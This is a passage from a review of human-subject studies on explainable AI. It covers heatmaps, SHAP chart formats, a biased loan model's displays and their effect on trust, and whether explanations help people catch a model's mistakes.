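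Image tasks also make it hard to tell what helped. People can recognise a dog without a heatmap, and Nguyen and colleagues found that they often judged the label correctly even when the heatmap missed the object. On everyday images, people were about as accurate with heatmaps from a program that finds the most conspicuous object without consulting the classifier (72.1%) as with Grad-CAM (72.6%). The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* found that benefits were less common when the task was about the image than when it was about the AI. The methods also differ in appearance. Grad-CAM colours broad areas while LIME cuts out patches, and such differences could affect people more than faithfulness does.

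Some researchers now train automatic scores on human judgements. Franchi's *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* presents PASTA, a score that predicts which explanations people will prefer. This restores human judgement to the evaluation, but preferences may be as poor a guide to understanding as the ratings in the curve experiment.

### Explanations that are deliberately wrong

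Other experiments compared correct explanations with wrong ones. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) had 136 people identify birds, first alone and then with advice from an AI, which was explained in words or with example pictures. Wrong explanations made people less accurate, especially those who knew little about birds. Cabitza and Natali (2024) paired correct advice with misleading explanations in logic puzzles and found that the explanations influenced people's decisions.

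In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) also tested what people could do once they no longer had the AI. They asked 160 people to sort buildings into three architectural styles. The AI's advice was always right, but for one group the explanation described features of a different style. Afterwards, everyone classified six more buildings without the AI.

| Help during the main task | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, alone |
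|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Advice and correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Advice and wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% |

While the AI was helping, people given wrong explanations did significantly worse than people given correct ones, but not significantly worse than people given only advice. Anyone who followed the advice every time would have got everything right, so these figures mainly measure how often people followed it.

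The data don't establish the abstract's further claim that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task later. The gap between 72.5% and 63.3% was not statistically significant, and the group with correct explanations was already about 7 points ahead in a test before the task. There is somewhat better evidence that wrong explanations gave people wrong ideas. When asked to describe the three styles, people who had read wrong explanations scored 55 out of 100, significantly below the 62 scored by people who had received only advice.

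These experiments give good reason to avoid plainly wrong explanations. They don't show whether a small improvement in faithfulness is worth having, because they compared only correct explanations with incorrect ones. They also measured how well people knew birds or buildings, or whether they followed the advice, neither of which requires understanding the model.

### How far the curve experiment reaches

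The curve experiment avoids both problems, but only by being very artificial. It used no real model, and its 85% measures how much of a known region the highlighting covers. No existing method has received that score, and nobody has shown how it corresponds to the deletion tests that researchers usually run on real models. Real heatmaps also have errors other than a highlighted region that has moved. Scattered errors might be easier to ignore, while an error that always favours the same irrelevant feature might be worse.

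The low scores with perfect heatmaps may partly reflect the format, since the heatmaps lacked the signed scores that helped people a lot in the wine, income and forest tasks. Some curves may also have been ambiguous even to someone who knew the rule, because the random part could hide the added bump. The whole session took about 12 minutes, and a longer tutorial or a different display might have helped many of the 28 people who did less well.

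Every group saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether a bad heatmap is worse than none. People at 55% may have learned nothing because the highlighting was useless, or because it drew their attention away from the right place. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) compared feature attributions with an uninformative "placebo explanation" and found that the attributions helped people's decisions only marginally, and in some cases made them worse.

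The abstract task made the test clean, but it also removed the knowledge people would normally bring. A cardiologist might notice that a heatmap on a heart trace is slightly off and look at the right beat anyway, or might reject an accurate heatmap because it marks something unexpected. The simulated AI also never made a mistake, so an accurate heatmap always showed a good reason. But the accurate explanation of the income model that favoured people aged 38 showed a bad reason, and several data scientists accepted it.

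## Which chart people understand, and what understanding does to trust

In the curve experiment, the heatmaps differed only in how accurate they were. Two recent studies, with more than 1,300 people between them, did the reverse, keeping the scores the same and changing how the screen displayed them. The display affected both understanding and trust, but the displays people understood best were not the ones that made them trust the model most.

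### Three drawings of the same scores

SHAP scores for a single prediction usually appear as a bar chart, a waterfall plot or a force plot. In the earlier example of the flat, the average prediction is 300, and the scores are +60 for size and +40 for the station. If the flat is also on the ground floor, which scores −20, the model predicts 380.

In a bar chart, every bar starts from the same line. Bars for features that raise the price extend right, and bars for features that lower it extend left. The lengths are easy to compare, but the chart doesn't have to show the 300 or the 380.

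A waterfall plot puts the bars on a price scale, ordered from the smallest score at the bottom to the largest at the top. The bottom bar starts at the average, and each bar after it starts where the one below ended, so readers can see how the scores add up from the average to the prediction.

A force plot is a single horizontal strip on the same scale. Features that raise the price are drawn on the left and those that lower it on the right, and the two sides meet at the prediction.

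| Feature and score | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, +60 | 0 to 60 | 320 to 380 | 320 to 380 |
| Station, +40 | 0 to 40 | 280 to 320 | 280 to 320 |
| Ground floor, −20 | 0 to −20 | 300 to 280 | 400 to 380 |

The force plot's strip therefore runs from 280 to 400, and no boundary marks the average of 300, which lies in the middle of the station's segment. This makes it hard to see that the scores explain the distance from 300 to 380.

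A less obvious problem with waterfall plots is that their intermediate values look like predictions. Without the ground floor, the plot would go from 300 to 340 for the station, then to 400 for size. But the model's average prediction for flats near a station is 320, not 340.

### Reading a house price

Collaris and colleagues tested the three charts on 267 people recruited online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The model predicted house prices in 1970s Boston from 12 features, such as the crime rate and the number of rooms. Each person saw two of the three charts, for two different houses, and answered nine questions about each. Two questions were about size, such as which feature contributed most. Four were about direction, such as whether a feature had a positive or negative impact. Three were about adding up scores, such as the combined effect of two features.

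Converting the published regression into percentages gives these shares of correct answers for a typical participant:

| Questions about | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Direction | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Adding up | 49% | 56% | 40% |

The bar chart and the waterfall plot did about equally well. The waterfall plot did better on adding up, which it is designed to show, but the difference was not significant. The force plot lowered people's overall scores by about six percentage points compared with the bar chart. People also found it less informative and took longer to answer the questions about size. Its disadvantage mostly disappeared when it was the second chart people saw, perhaps because they had learned how to read it from the first.

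Some of SHAP's default designs are odd. Its charts use red for features that raise the prediction, the waterfall plot runs from bottom to top, and the force plot puts positive scores on the left, where most charts put negative ones. Collaris and colleagues changed the waterfall plot's reading direction and swapped the sides of the force plot, then repeated the experiment with 279 new people. The redesigned charts did not clearly improve people's answers. The force plot's disadvantage also seemed smaller in the second experiment, so the evidence against it is only moderate. But neither experiment suggested that people need the more complicated charts, and Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend bar charts.

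Across all 546 participants, neither familiarity with charts nor knowledge of AI changed which chart people read best, although the researchers had expected experienced people to get more out of the complicated charts. Those who said they knew more about AI found the charts more informative but answered slightly worse. All of these traits were self-reported, and the questionnaire for "cognitive skills" mostly asked whether people enjoy thinking, with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems." A test of how well people actually read charts might have given a different result.

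None of the charts prevented the most common mistake. When asked what would happen to the predicted price if a certain feature increased, 91% of participants said the price would rise or fall. The correct answer was that you can't tell from SHAP scores. Collaris and colleagues suspect that people used common sense, for example that more crime makes houses cheaper. Wrong answers to this question also explain part of the low scores for direction.

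Some of the questions about adding up may have had the opposite problem and rewarded a misreading. They asked which features would put the price above a certain amount if the model considered them. In the original flat example, with a threshold of 350, size seems to be enough because the bars add up to 300 + 60 = 360. But the model's average prediction for flats of that size is only 340. A participant could get full marks for adding up the bars and still be wrong about the model. Collaris and colleagues acknowledge that they tested people's understanding of the explanation as a stand-in for their understanding of the model.

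### Six displays of a biased loan model

Banks and hospitals also want to know whether a display affects people's trust. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 818 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The model in the study recommended whether to give someone a loan, based on age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex. It was heavily biased against women, approving 24% of men but only 1.4% of women in a test.

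In the main study, 438 people each saw one of six displays, applied to the same seven scenarios. Three scenarios involved men, three involved women, and the last compared a man and a woman who differed only in gender. The model approved one of them and refused the other.

Four of the displays gave a score for each feature: SHAP's waterfall plot, SHAP's force plot, LIME's bar chart with an added table and the predicted probabilities, and ELI5's table with coloured rows. The other two, *ceteris-paribus profiles* and *Anchors*, left readers to work out how much each feature mattered. Ceteris-paribus profiles are curves that show how the prediction would change if one feature changed and the rest stayed the same. Anchors gives an if-then rule with conditions under which the model almost always makes the same recommendation.

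The researchers standardised the scores and the order of the features across displays, so the LIME results below reflect its layout more than its method.

The comprehension score is the number of correct answers about whether the model would approve the loan, which feature mattered most, and which features pushed towards yes or no. The perceived bias score counts answers, for example that the model was unfair or that it included discriminating factors. The trust score combines ratings of the model's accuracy with people's willingness to let it decide about loans. The three scales have different lengths, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

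| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The four displays with scores did far better on comprehension, partly because of the questions. Most of the points came from asking which features pushed which way, which people can read directly from a signed bar but had to work out from the curves. Kaufman and colleagues point out that the curves aren't designed to show importance. The curves are much better suited to showing what would happen if a feature increased. In the house-price study, 91% of participants got a question about this wrong, but the loan survey didn't include one.

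The results for SHAP's two plots are fairly consistent with those of Collaris and colleagues. The force plot was only one point behind the waterfall plot, and the bars in LIME's layout did at least as well as either. Participants again found red for positive scores counterintuitive. When asked what had helped them understand the model, 186 mentioned colour and 16 mentioned the base value (the average prediction). Another 52 called the base value one of the least helpful elements, although every SHAP score is measured from it.

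### How noticing bias lowers trust

The last two columns of the table show that the less bias people perceived with a display, the more they trusted the model.

Individual participants who understood the model better also tended to trust it less. The correlation was modest, at −0.28. Kaufman and colleagues tested whether perceived bias could account for it, using a *mediation analysis*, which splits a relationship into a part that runs through a third variable and a part that doesn't:

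$$\text{comprehension}\;\xrightarrow{+0.27}\;\text{perceived bias}\;\xrightarrow{-2.35}\;\text{trust}$$

On average, people who scored 10 points higher on comprehension perceived 2.7 points more bias, which went with about 6.3 points less trust (2.35 for each point of perceived bias). People who could read the display were more likely to notice that the model treated men and women differently, and they trusted it less for that reason. Understanding doesn't seem to lower trust by itself, since the effect that didn't run through perceived bias was close to zero (+0.05 per point of comprehension, not significant).

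The analysis can't establish this order of events, because the same people answered all the questions in the same session. Someone who dislikes automated lending may rate any model as both unfair and untrustworthy. The measure of perceived bias was also broader than its name suggests. It counted people who disagreed that the model used all the features it should, and someone might reasonably disagree because the model had no information about debts or previous loans.

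### Three experiments on cause

Kaufman and colleagues then ran three experiments to test the links, with about 75 people in each group. They report the results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.44 means a random person from the higher-scoring group scores above a random person from the other group about 62% of the time. The figure is about 56% for a *d* of 0.2 and 50% when there is no difference.

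| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers added to the curves | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Fairer model, same display | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Bias harder to notice, same model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

In the first experiment, half of the participants saw only the ordinary curves for the biased model. The others could also point at a curve to see a number showing how much the feature had contributed and in which direction. The numbers made the model much easier to understand, and the participants who could see them perceived more bias and trusted the model less.

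For the second experiment, the researchers combined the elements that had worked best into one display, including LIME's probability bar and the force plot's coloured bars. They also trained a fairer model, which had to approve similar shares of men and women and of older and younger people. It was slightly less accurate than the biased model (79.0% against 81.4%). Participants saw one of the two models in this display, and those who saw the fairer one perceived less bias and trusted it more.

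The third experiment used only the biased model. In one version of the new display, people could point at a feature to open its curve. The other had no curves, and the researchers removed its axes to simplify it. People with the curves understood the model about as well as those without, but they perceived less bias and trusted the model more. The paper gives the size of the effect on trust as 0.19 in its introduction and 0.20 in its results.

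These effects are not equally well established. The paper reports *p*-values below 0.001 for trust in all three experiments, meaning that chance would produce such a difference less than once in a thousand times. But with two groups of about 75 people each, a *d* of 0.2 would normally give a *p*-value of around 0.2 if each person counts once. The analysis presumably counted the answers to all seven scenarios separately, although one person's answers tend to be alike. If each person counts once, the effect of the fairer model on trust is large enough to remain statistically significant, but the effect of the version with curves is not. The curves' effect is still plausible because results from the original six displays had suggested it, but the experiment should be repeated with more people.

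A weakness of the fairness experiment is that some participants may have trusted the fairer model more because they liked its decisions, without noticing that it was fairer. The fairer model recommends loans for different people, and in the main study, people trusted the model far more when they expected it to give them a loan, or to refuse them for a good reason (*d* = 1.26).

### Why a rise in trust is not success

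Despite these doubts, the experiments show why a rise in trust can't count as success by itself. Trust rose when the model became fairer, as it should, but it also seems to have risen when the model stayed just as biased and the display made the bias harder to notice. A questionnaire that measures only trust can't distinguish these two cases.

If a bank tested the six displays on its customers and picked the one with the highest trust score, it would choose the curves (58.3) and reject the force plot (45.8). But the curves had the second-lowest comprehension and the lowest perceived bias, even though the model approved men about 17 times as often as women. The bank would have picked, perhaps unintentionally, the display that best concealed the disparity.

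This can happen without anyone being dishonest. The curves in the third experiment were accurate and gave people more information about the model than the simpler version did, so a designer might well add them to be thorough. Comprehension tests wouldn't have caught the problem, because the scores hardly changed. People could say which features pushed towards a refusal without asking whether sex should be one of them.

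A display that made people suspicious of a fair and accurate model would do harm, so a fall in trust isn't success by itself. The study tested the six displays only with the biased model, so it doesn't show that understanding makes people trust AI less in general. It also doesn't show whether the curves make people trust every model more or only hide the faults of bad ones.

A better test would be to show people a good model and a bad one in the same display and measure how much more they trust the good one. Kaufman and colleagues did this only with the display they built for the second experiment.

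Perceived bias can't replace trust as the measure of success, because people also perceive bias for reasons unrelated to what the model does. Some participants thought even the fairer model discriminated because its features included sex and age. All 19 non-binary participants thought their model discriminated, whichever one they saw. Kaufman and colleagues think these participants may have felt excluded because the dataset included only men and women.

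### Rules, counterfactuals and plain text

Delaunay (2023), in *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, compared feature attributions, if-then rules and counterfactuals, each as a graphic and as text. The study split 280 participants into 14 groups of 20 across two tasks, predicting a person's risk of obesity and a defendant's risk of reoffending. Each task had one group for each combination of explanation type and format, plus a control group that saw no explanations.

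For each of four cases, participants made their own prediction, saw the model's prediction and the explanation, and ticked the features they thought the model had used. They could then change their prediction. Delaunay calculated what share of the ticked features the explanation had named. If someone ticked three features and the explanation named only one of them, the score was one third.

In the obesity task, the median score was 0.9 with rules, above 0.5 with attributions, and about 0.3 with counterfactuals, which was no better than with no explanation. A rule is ideal for this task because it names a few features, and the task asks people to tick them. The loan study asked which feature mattered most and in which direction each one affected the prediction. Rules are much less useful for answering those questions, and the rules from Anchors had the lowest comprehension score of all in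 that study.

The task also partly explains the poor result for counterfactuals. A counterfactual might show that the model would have predicted a lower risk if the person had exercised more. That doesn't mean the model ignored age or diet, so people who ticked those as well may have been right. Delaunay recognises this and suggests testing counterfactuals with what-if questions instead. Readers therefore learn little from a ranking of explanation formats unless they know which question people had to answer.

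Whether text or graphics worked better depended on the type of explanation. In the obesity task, people found more of the relevant features when attributions and rules were shown as text, but they did better with counterfactuals shown as graphics. The attribution result is awkward for designers, who nearly always show attributions as charts.

Graphics also made people in that task more confident in their final predictions. Delaunay suspects that people think more work went into a complicated picture. The same impression could help explain why people trusted the loan model more when its display had extra curves, but neither study tested this.

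The results on trust partly agree with the loan study, in that an explanation people understood less again went with greater acceptance of the model. In the obesity task, people with counterfactuals did worst at identifying the features but were more likely to switch to the model's prediction than people with attributions or rules. However, people without any explanation also switched more often, which suggests that attributions and rules made people hesitate, rather than that counterfactuals persuaded them. Delaunay didn't measure perceived bias, so we don't know whether it explains the difference.

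The trust questionnaire showed no differences between the explanation types, and the differences in switching appeared only in the obesity task. With 20 people per group, both results are uncertain. The control group followed the model at least as readily as most of the other groups, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion in the defence slides that explanations help people trust the model's prediction.

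Some participants complained about the scores themselves, which a change of format would not fix. One of Delaunay's participants didn't understand why the AI "kept selecting different criteria to assess each individual". Criteria normally vary between explanations of single predictions, but the screen had no note explaining this. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, a participant who had seen feature scores wanted "more insights about how the weights were generated".

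Delaunay found no correlation between people's ratings of their own understanding and how well they had identified the features. In the loan study, the two were weakly correlated (0.33). When the survey asked what was good and bad about the explanation, some people in the control groups didn't seem to notice that they had never received one. One of them wrote that the explanation was easy to read but lacked specific information about the tool.

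## Do explanations help people catch a model's mistakes?

People who could read the loan model's display were more likely to notice its bias, but they only had to give their opinion of the model. At work, a person usually gets a model's advice on one case and has to accept or overrule it, so a useful explanation would help them tell good advice from bad. Most experiments have found that explanations don't do this, except in some cases where the explanation makes the answer easy to check.

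### Flats with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. With a model's help, participants estimated the sale prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side. In the first experiment, everyone saw the same eight features and the same predicted price for each flat, and only the description of the model varied. The model used either two of the features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or all eight, and people saw either its formula or just its output. The formula was a weighted sum that added $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom.

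This experiment had 1,250 participants, who practised on ten flats and then worked through twelve more. For each of the twelve, four groups guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves, while a fifth group had no model.

People who saw the two-feature formula were much better at guessing the model's output (Cohen's *d* of roughly 0.9, converted from the published test). They also said they were slightly more confident in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But on ordinary flats they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. Following it more closely would have helped them, since its estimates were on average more accurate than theirs.

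The last two flats tested whether people could catch an error. Both had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other had three. The model ignored the mismatch between bedrooms and bathrooms, so it priced the three-bathroom flat $700,000 higher than an otherwise identical flat with one bathroom. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't, even though the formula showed where the error came from. On the two-bathroom flat, whose real sale price was known, people without a model made the best estimates.

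The harm from seeing the formula was small, with a *d* of about 0.2 for the three-bathroom flat. The harm was somewhat larger (about 0.3) in a second experiment, where 750 new people saw prices divided by ten, which made them closer to prices in the rest of the country.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they heard of any model, then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. This allowed the researchers to calculate the *weight of advice*:

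$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $m$ the model's prediction and $u_2$ the final estimate. Someone who starts at $600,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $800,000 has a weight of 0.5. The measure separates people whom the model influenced from people who agreed with it anyway. The weight was about the same for the simple visible model and the complex hidden one. This time, people who saw the formula were no worse at correcting the errors.

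Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that a screen full of numbers distracts people from odd facts about a flat, and that people who have already made their own estimate are more likely to have noticed those facts. They tested part of this in a fourth experiment with 800 people, half of whom were warned when a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting the price when they got no warning, but there was no significant difference when they did. Such a warning is a simple remedy, but it requires software that can recognise an unusual case.

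### Advice that comes with reasons

Many earlier studies reported that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that the AI in these studies was far better at the task than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone got 51% right, the AI got 87%, and people with the AI's help got 75%. Explanations could have helped simply by persuading people to follow the AI, and people who followed it every time would have done better.

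Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some worked alone, and others saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. The rest also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument for an answer to the logic question.

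On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI alone got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%, better than either alone. People who saw the words behind the AI's answer highlighted got 88%. No style of explanation was significantly better than the confidence score alone on any of the three tasks. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

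The book reviews were a partial exception, since highlighting improved accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, and everyone learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have become wary of the AI. But each set of 50 reviews contained only eight AI errors, the same ones for everyone, so a few unusual reviews could explain the difference between books and beer.

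The researchers also tried highlighting the evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. To benefit from doubting the AI, they also had to find the right answer themselves.

### Explanations that say nothing

If explanations make people accept good and bad advice alike, their content may hardly matter. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues took this idea from an old experiment at a library photocopier in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). When a researcher asked to go first, 60% of people agreed. When the researcher added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93% agreed, almost as many as when the researcher gave a real reason (94%).

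Eiband and colleagues had 30 people plan meals in a diet app for an imaginary mother who dislikes salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations. Ten got empty ones, for example that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten got real reasons and a figure for how certain the app was.

| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
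|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trust the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

These groups were tiny, and everyone in them had a background in IT. Salad also wasn't clearly the wrong choice, so the study doesn't measure overreliance.

Two other experiments had nearly the opposite result. In Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, gave people made-up but plausible explanations of an AI's predictions about which Eurovision songs were winners. Fewer people followed the AI than when it gave no explanation, and participants tended to go with their own intuition.

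The difference may be because the diet app's empty phrases gave people nothing to disagree with, whereas people can compare an explanation of a song or a picture with their own impression. *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, a study from October 2026, also found that people trusted a model less when its output clashed with their expectations. One participant saw the predicted risk rise as weight fell and said they would have trusted the model more "if it did what I thought it was going to do". Such doubts can lead people to reject good advice as well as bad.

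### What people hear first and what they see later

A company might try to prevent both problems by telling users in advance how good its model is. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 people chosen to represent the British population. Participants saw an AI's predictions for 15 images of skin lesions. Each image came with a score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a heatmap. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, both on scales from 0 to 100. Those who made the best estimates earned a bonus.

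The researchers varied people's expectations and experience separately. They used five introductions: no examples, two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, one of each, and one of each plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the AI's output a lot. They also used five sets of 15 images, and the AI made different mistakes in each set.

Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference to trust. Compared with the introduction that had no examples, the demonstration of the AI's weaknesses inconsistently changed people's ratings of single cases and had no reliable effect on their answers to a general trust questionnaire. People's trust also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

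Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had heard beforehand. The set of images explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust and the AI's actual performance, while the introduction explained about 3%. However, much of the 31% comes from how they measured the gap. The AI's performance differed between the sets, so the gap would have differed too, even if everyone had rated their trust at 70 out of 100 for every case. In the trust ratings themselves, the images and the introduction explained nearly the same share of the variation, at 6.4% and 5.4%.

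It also isn't surprising that nobody improved with practice, since the participants weren't told which lesions were cancerous. The study's evidence that a short introduction has little effect is stronger than its evidence that experience has a large one. The study collected only ratings, so it can't show whether anyone would have followed the advice.

### Why trust and reliance come apart

Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. But people who trust a model more don't necessarily make better use of it. The two are easy to confuse, partly because researchers sometimes call both "trust." For example, *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) measures trust by both questionnaire answers and how often people switch to the model's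 prediction.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) studied an assistant that explains an AI's advice in conversation, and measured people's trust separately from their reliance on the advice. People with higher trust scores agreed with the AI more and switched to its answer more often. This helped them when the AI was right and they had been wrong. But they were also more likely to give up a correct answer when the AI was wrong, and the harm cancelled out the benefit.

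A trust score is a single number for the whole system. Someone who rates a model 6 out of 7 is no better than anyone else at knowing which cases it got wrong, so high trust tends to make people accept more of its advice, correct or not. Reliance also depends on how hard it is to work out the answer alone and how serious a mistake would be.

### A user who follows the advice 95 times

Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. A user follows the advice in 95 cases. How well the user does depends on which five pieces of advice they rejected, because rejecting the advice means giving the opposite answer.

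| User | Follows correct advice (of 80) | Follows wrong advice (of 20) | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 95 times, rejects five errors | 80 | 15 | 85 |
| Follows 95 times, rejects five at random (on average) | 76 | 19 | 77 |
| Follows 95 times, rejects five correct answers | 75 | 20 | 75 |
| Always follows | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Follows 80 times, rejects 20 at random (on average) | 64 | 16 | 68 |
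| Follows 80 times, rejects exactly the errors | 80 | 0 | 100 |

The first three users have the same acceptance rate, but one does better than the model alone and the other two do worse. At a 95% acceptance rate, a user rejects only five cases and so follows at least 15 of the model's 20 errors. Even the best of the three therefore has an overreliance of 75%.

Lower overreliance isn't necessarily an improvement either. If a warning made the second user more suspicious in general, he might reject 20 cases at random instead of five. His overreliance would fall from 95% to 80%, but he would make nine more mistakes. Researchers therefore also need to report how many final decisions were correct.

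The last row shows perfectly calibrated reliance, but no real user could be expected to achieve it. Fok and Weld (2023) object in *In Search of Verifiability* to judging reliance only by how each case turned out. Two loan applicants with identical data may get the same prediction, and then one repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, following the model was appropriate for one and inappropriate for the other, though nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld suggest asking whether the person relied on whichever was more likely to be right, the model or their own judgment, given what was known at the time.

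By that standard, a user who would get only 60 of 100 cases right alone, and who can't tell when the model is wrong, should follow the model every time. An explanation can improve on this only if it helps the user see which of the model's answers are likely to be wrong.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people accept bad advice because checking it is too much work. Checking feature scores or highlighted words often takes about as long as doing the task, so people skip it. If this is right, explanations should help when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

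They tested this with mazes, in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of a maze's four possible exits could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people in a pilot study. Having four exits made the results easier to interpret, because someone who guesses will match only a quarter of the AI's errors by luck, compared with half on a yes-or-no question.

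Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. As in most earlier studies, the highlighting didn't clearly reduce overreliance in small and medium-sized mazes. In large mazes of 50 by 50 squares it did, and people's overall accuracy rose too. Checking whether a route crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a maze of that size.

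The format of the explanation also mattered. Describing the same route in words ("left, up, right, up") was no better than giving no explanation, because people had to work through the directions one by one. Another 15 people saw routes that turned blue after crossing a wall, and none followed any of the wrong advice. People also relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, which suggests that people overrely on advice partly because they decide that checking it isn't worth the effort.

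Fok and Weld argue more generally that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. In one of their examples, an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the supporting sentence in an encyclopedia, so the reader can check the answer at a glance. In another, it labels a film review positive and highlights some praise, but the reader still has to read the rest, which may be negative.

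Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, mostly with feature importance or highlighted text, the explanation didn't let people verify the answer. People and the AI together did better than either alone in only three of these, and in those three they also did so without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they sorted the explanations. It would be more convincing if people who didn't know the results had done the sorting.

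Mazes are also an ideal case, since the path is itself proof of the answer and every wrong path visibly crossed a wall. A SHAP chart for a loan has no comparable sign of error. It shows how much income raised the predicted risk, and that figure may be accurate whether or not the applicant goes on to default. Feature scores can sometimes expose an absurd reason, such as a cancer model's reliance on a mark outside the lung. However, a wrong prediction can have a sensible reason, and a careful reader may reject a correct prediction because the model's reason for it was absurd.

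### Making people think first

Another approach is to keep the same explanation but change when people see it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals, find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, with or without a confidence score. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think, which doctors call *cognitive forcing*. They had to decide on their own before seeing the advice, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. These are the results for finding the ingredient:

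| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Made to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Making people think first clearly reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that people who were made to think did somewhat worse when it was right (about 67% correct, against 72%). They became more sceptical of the AI in general, but only slightly better at telling when to doubt it. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, the drop in overreliance was small and not significant.

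The three designs in this study didn't differ significantly, so it doesn't show that answering before seeing the advice works better than the other two, though people often cite it as evidence for that approach. The third flat-price experiment adds some support, since seeing the formula did no harm there when people had made their own estimates first. But that experiment also changed other things, such as the amount of practice.

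People who trusted the AI more also followed more of its wrong advice about the ingredient, while trust had no significant link with following correct advice. People also did worse on the AI's errors when they liked the system more. Customer ratings could mislead a company selling such a design, as they could with the loan displays. When people had to get both ingredients right, only those who said they enjoy demanding thinking improved significantly on the AI's errors with such a design.

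### Averages over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work.

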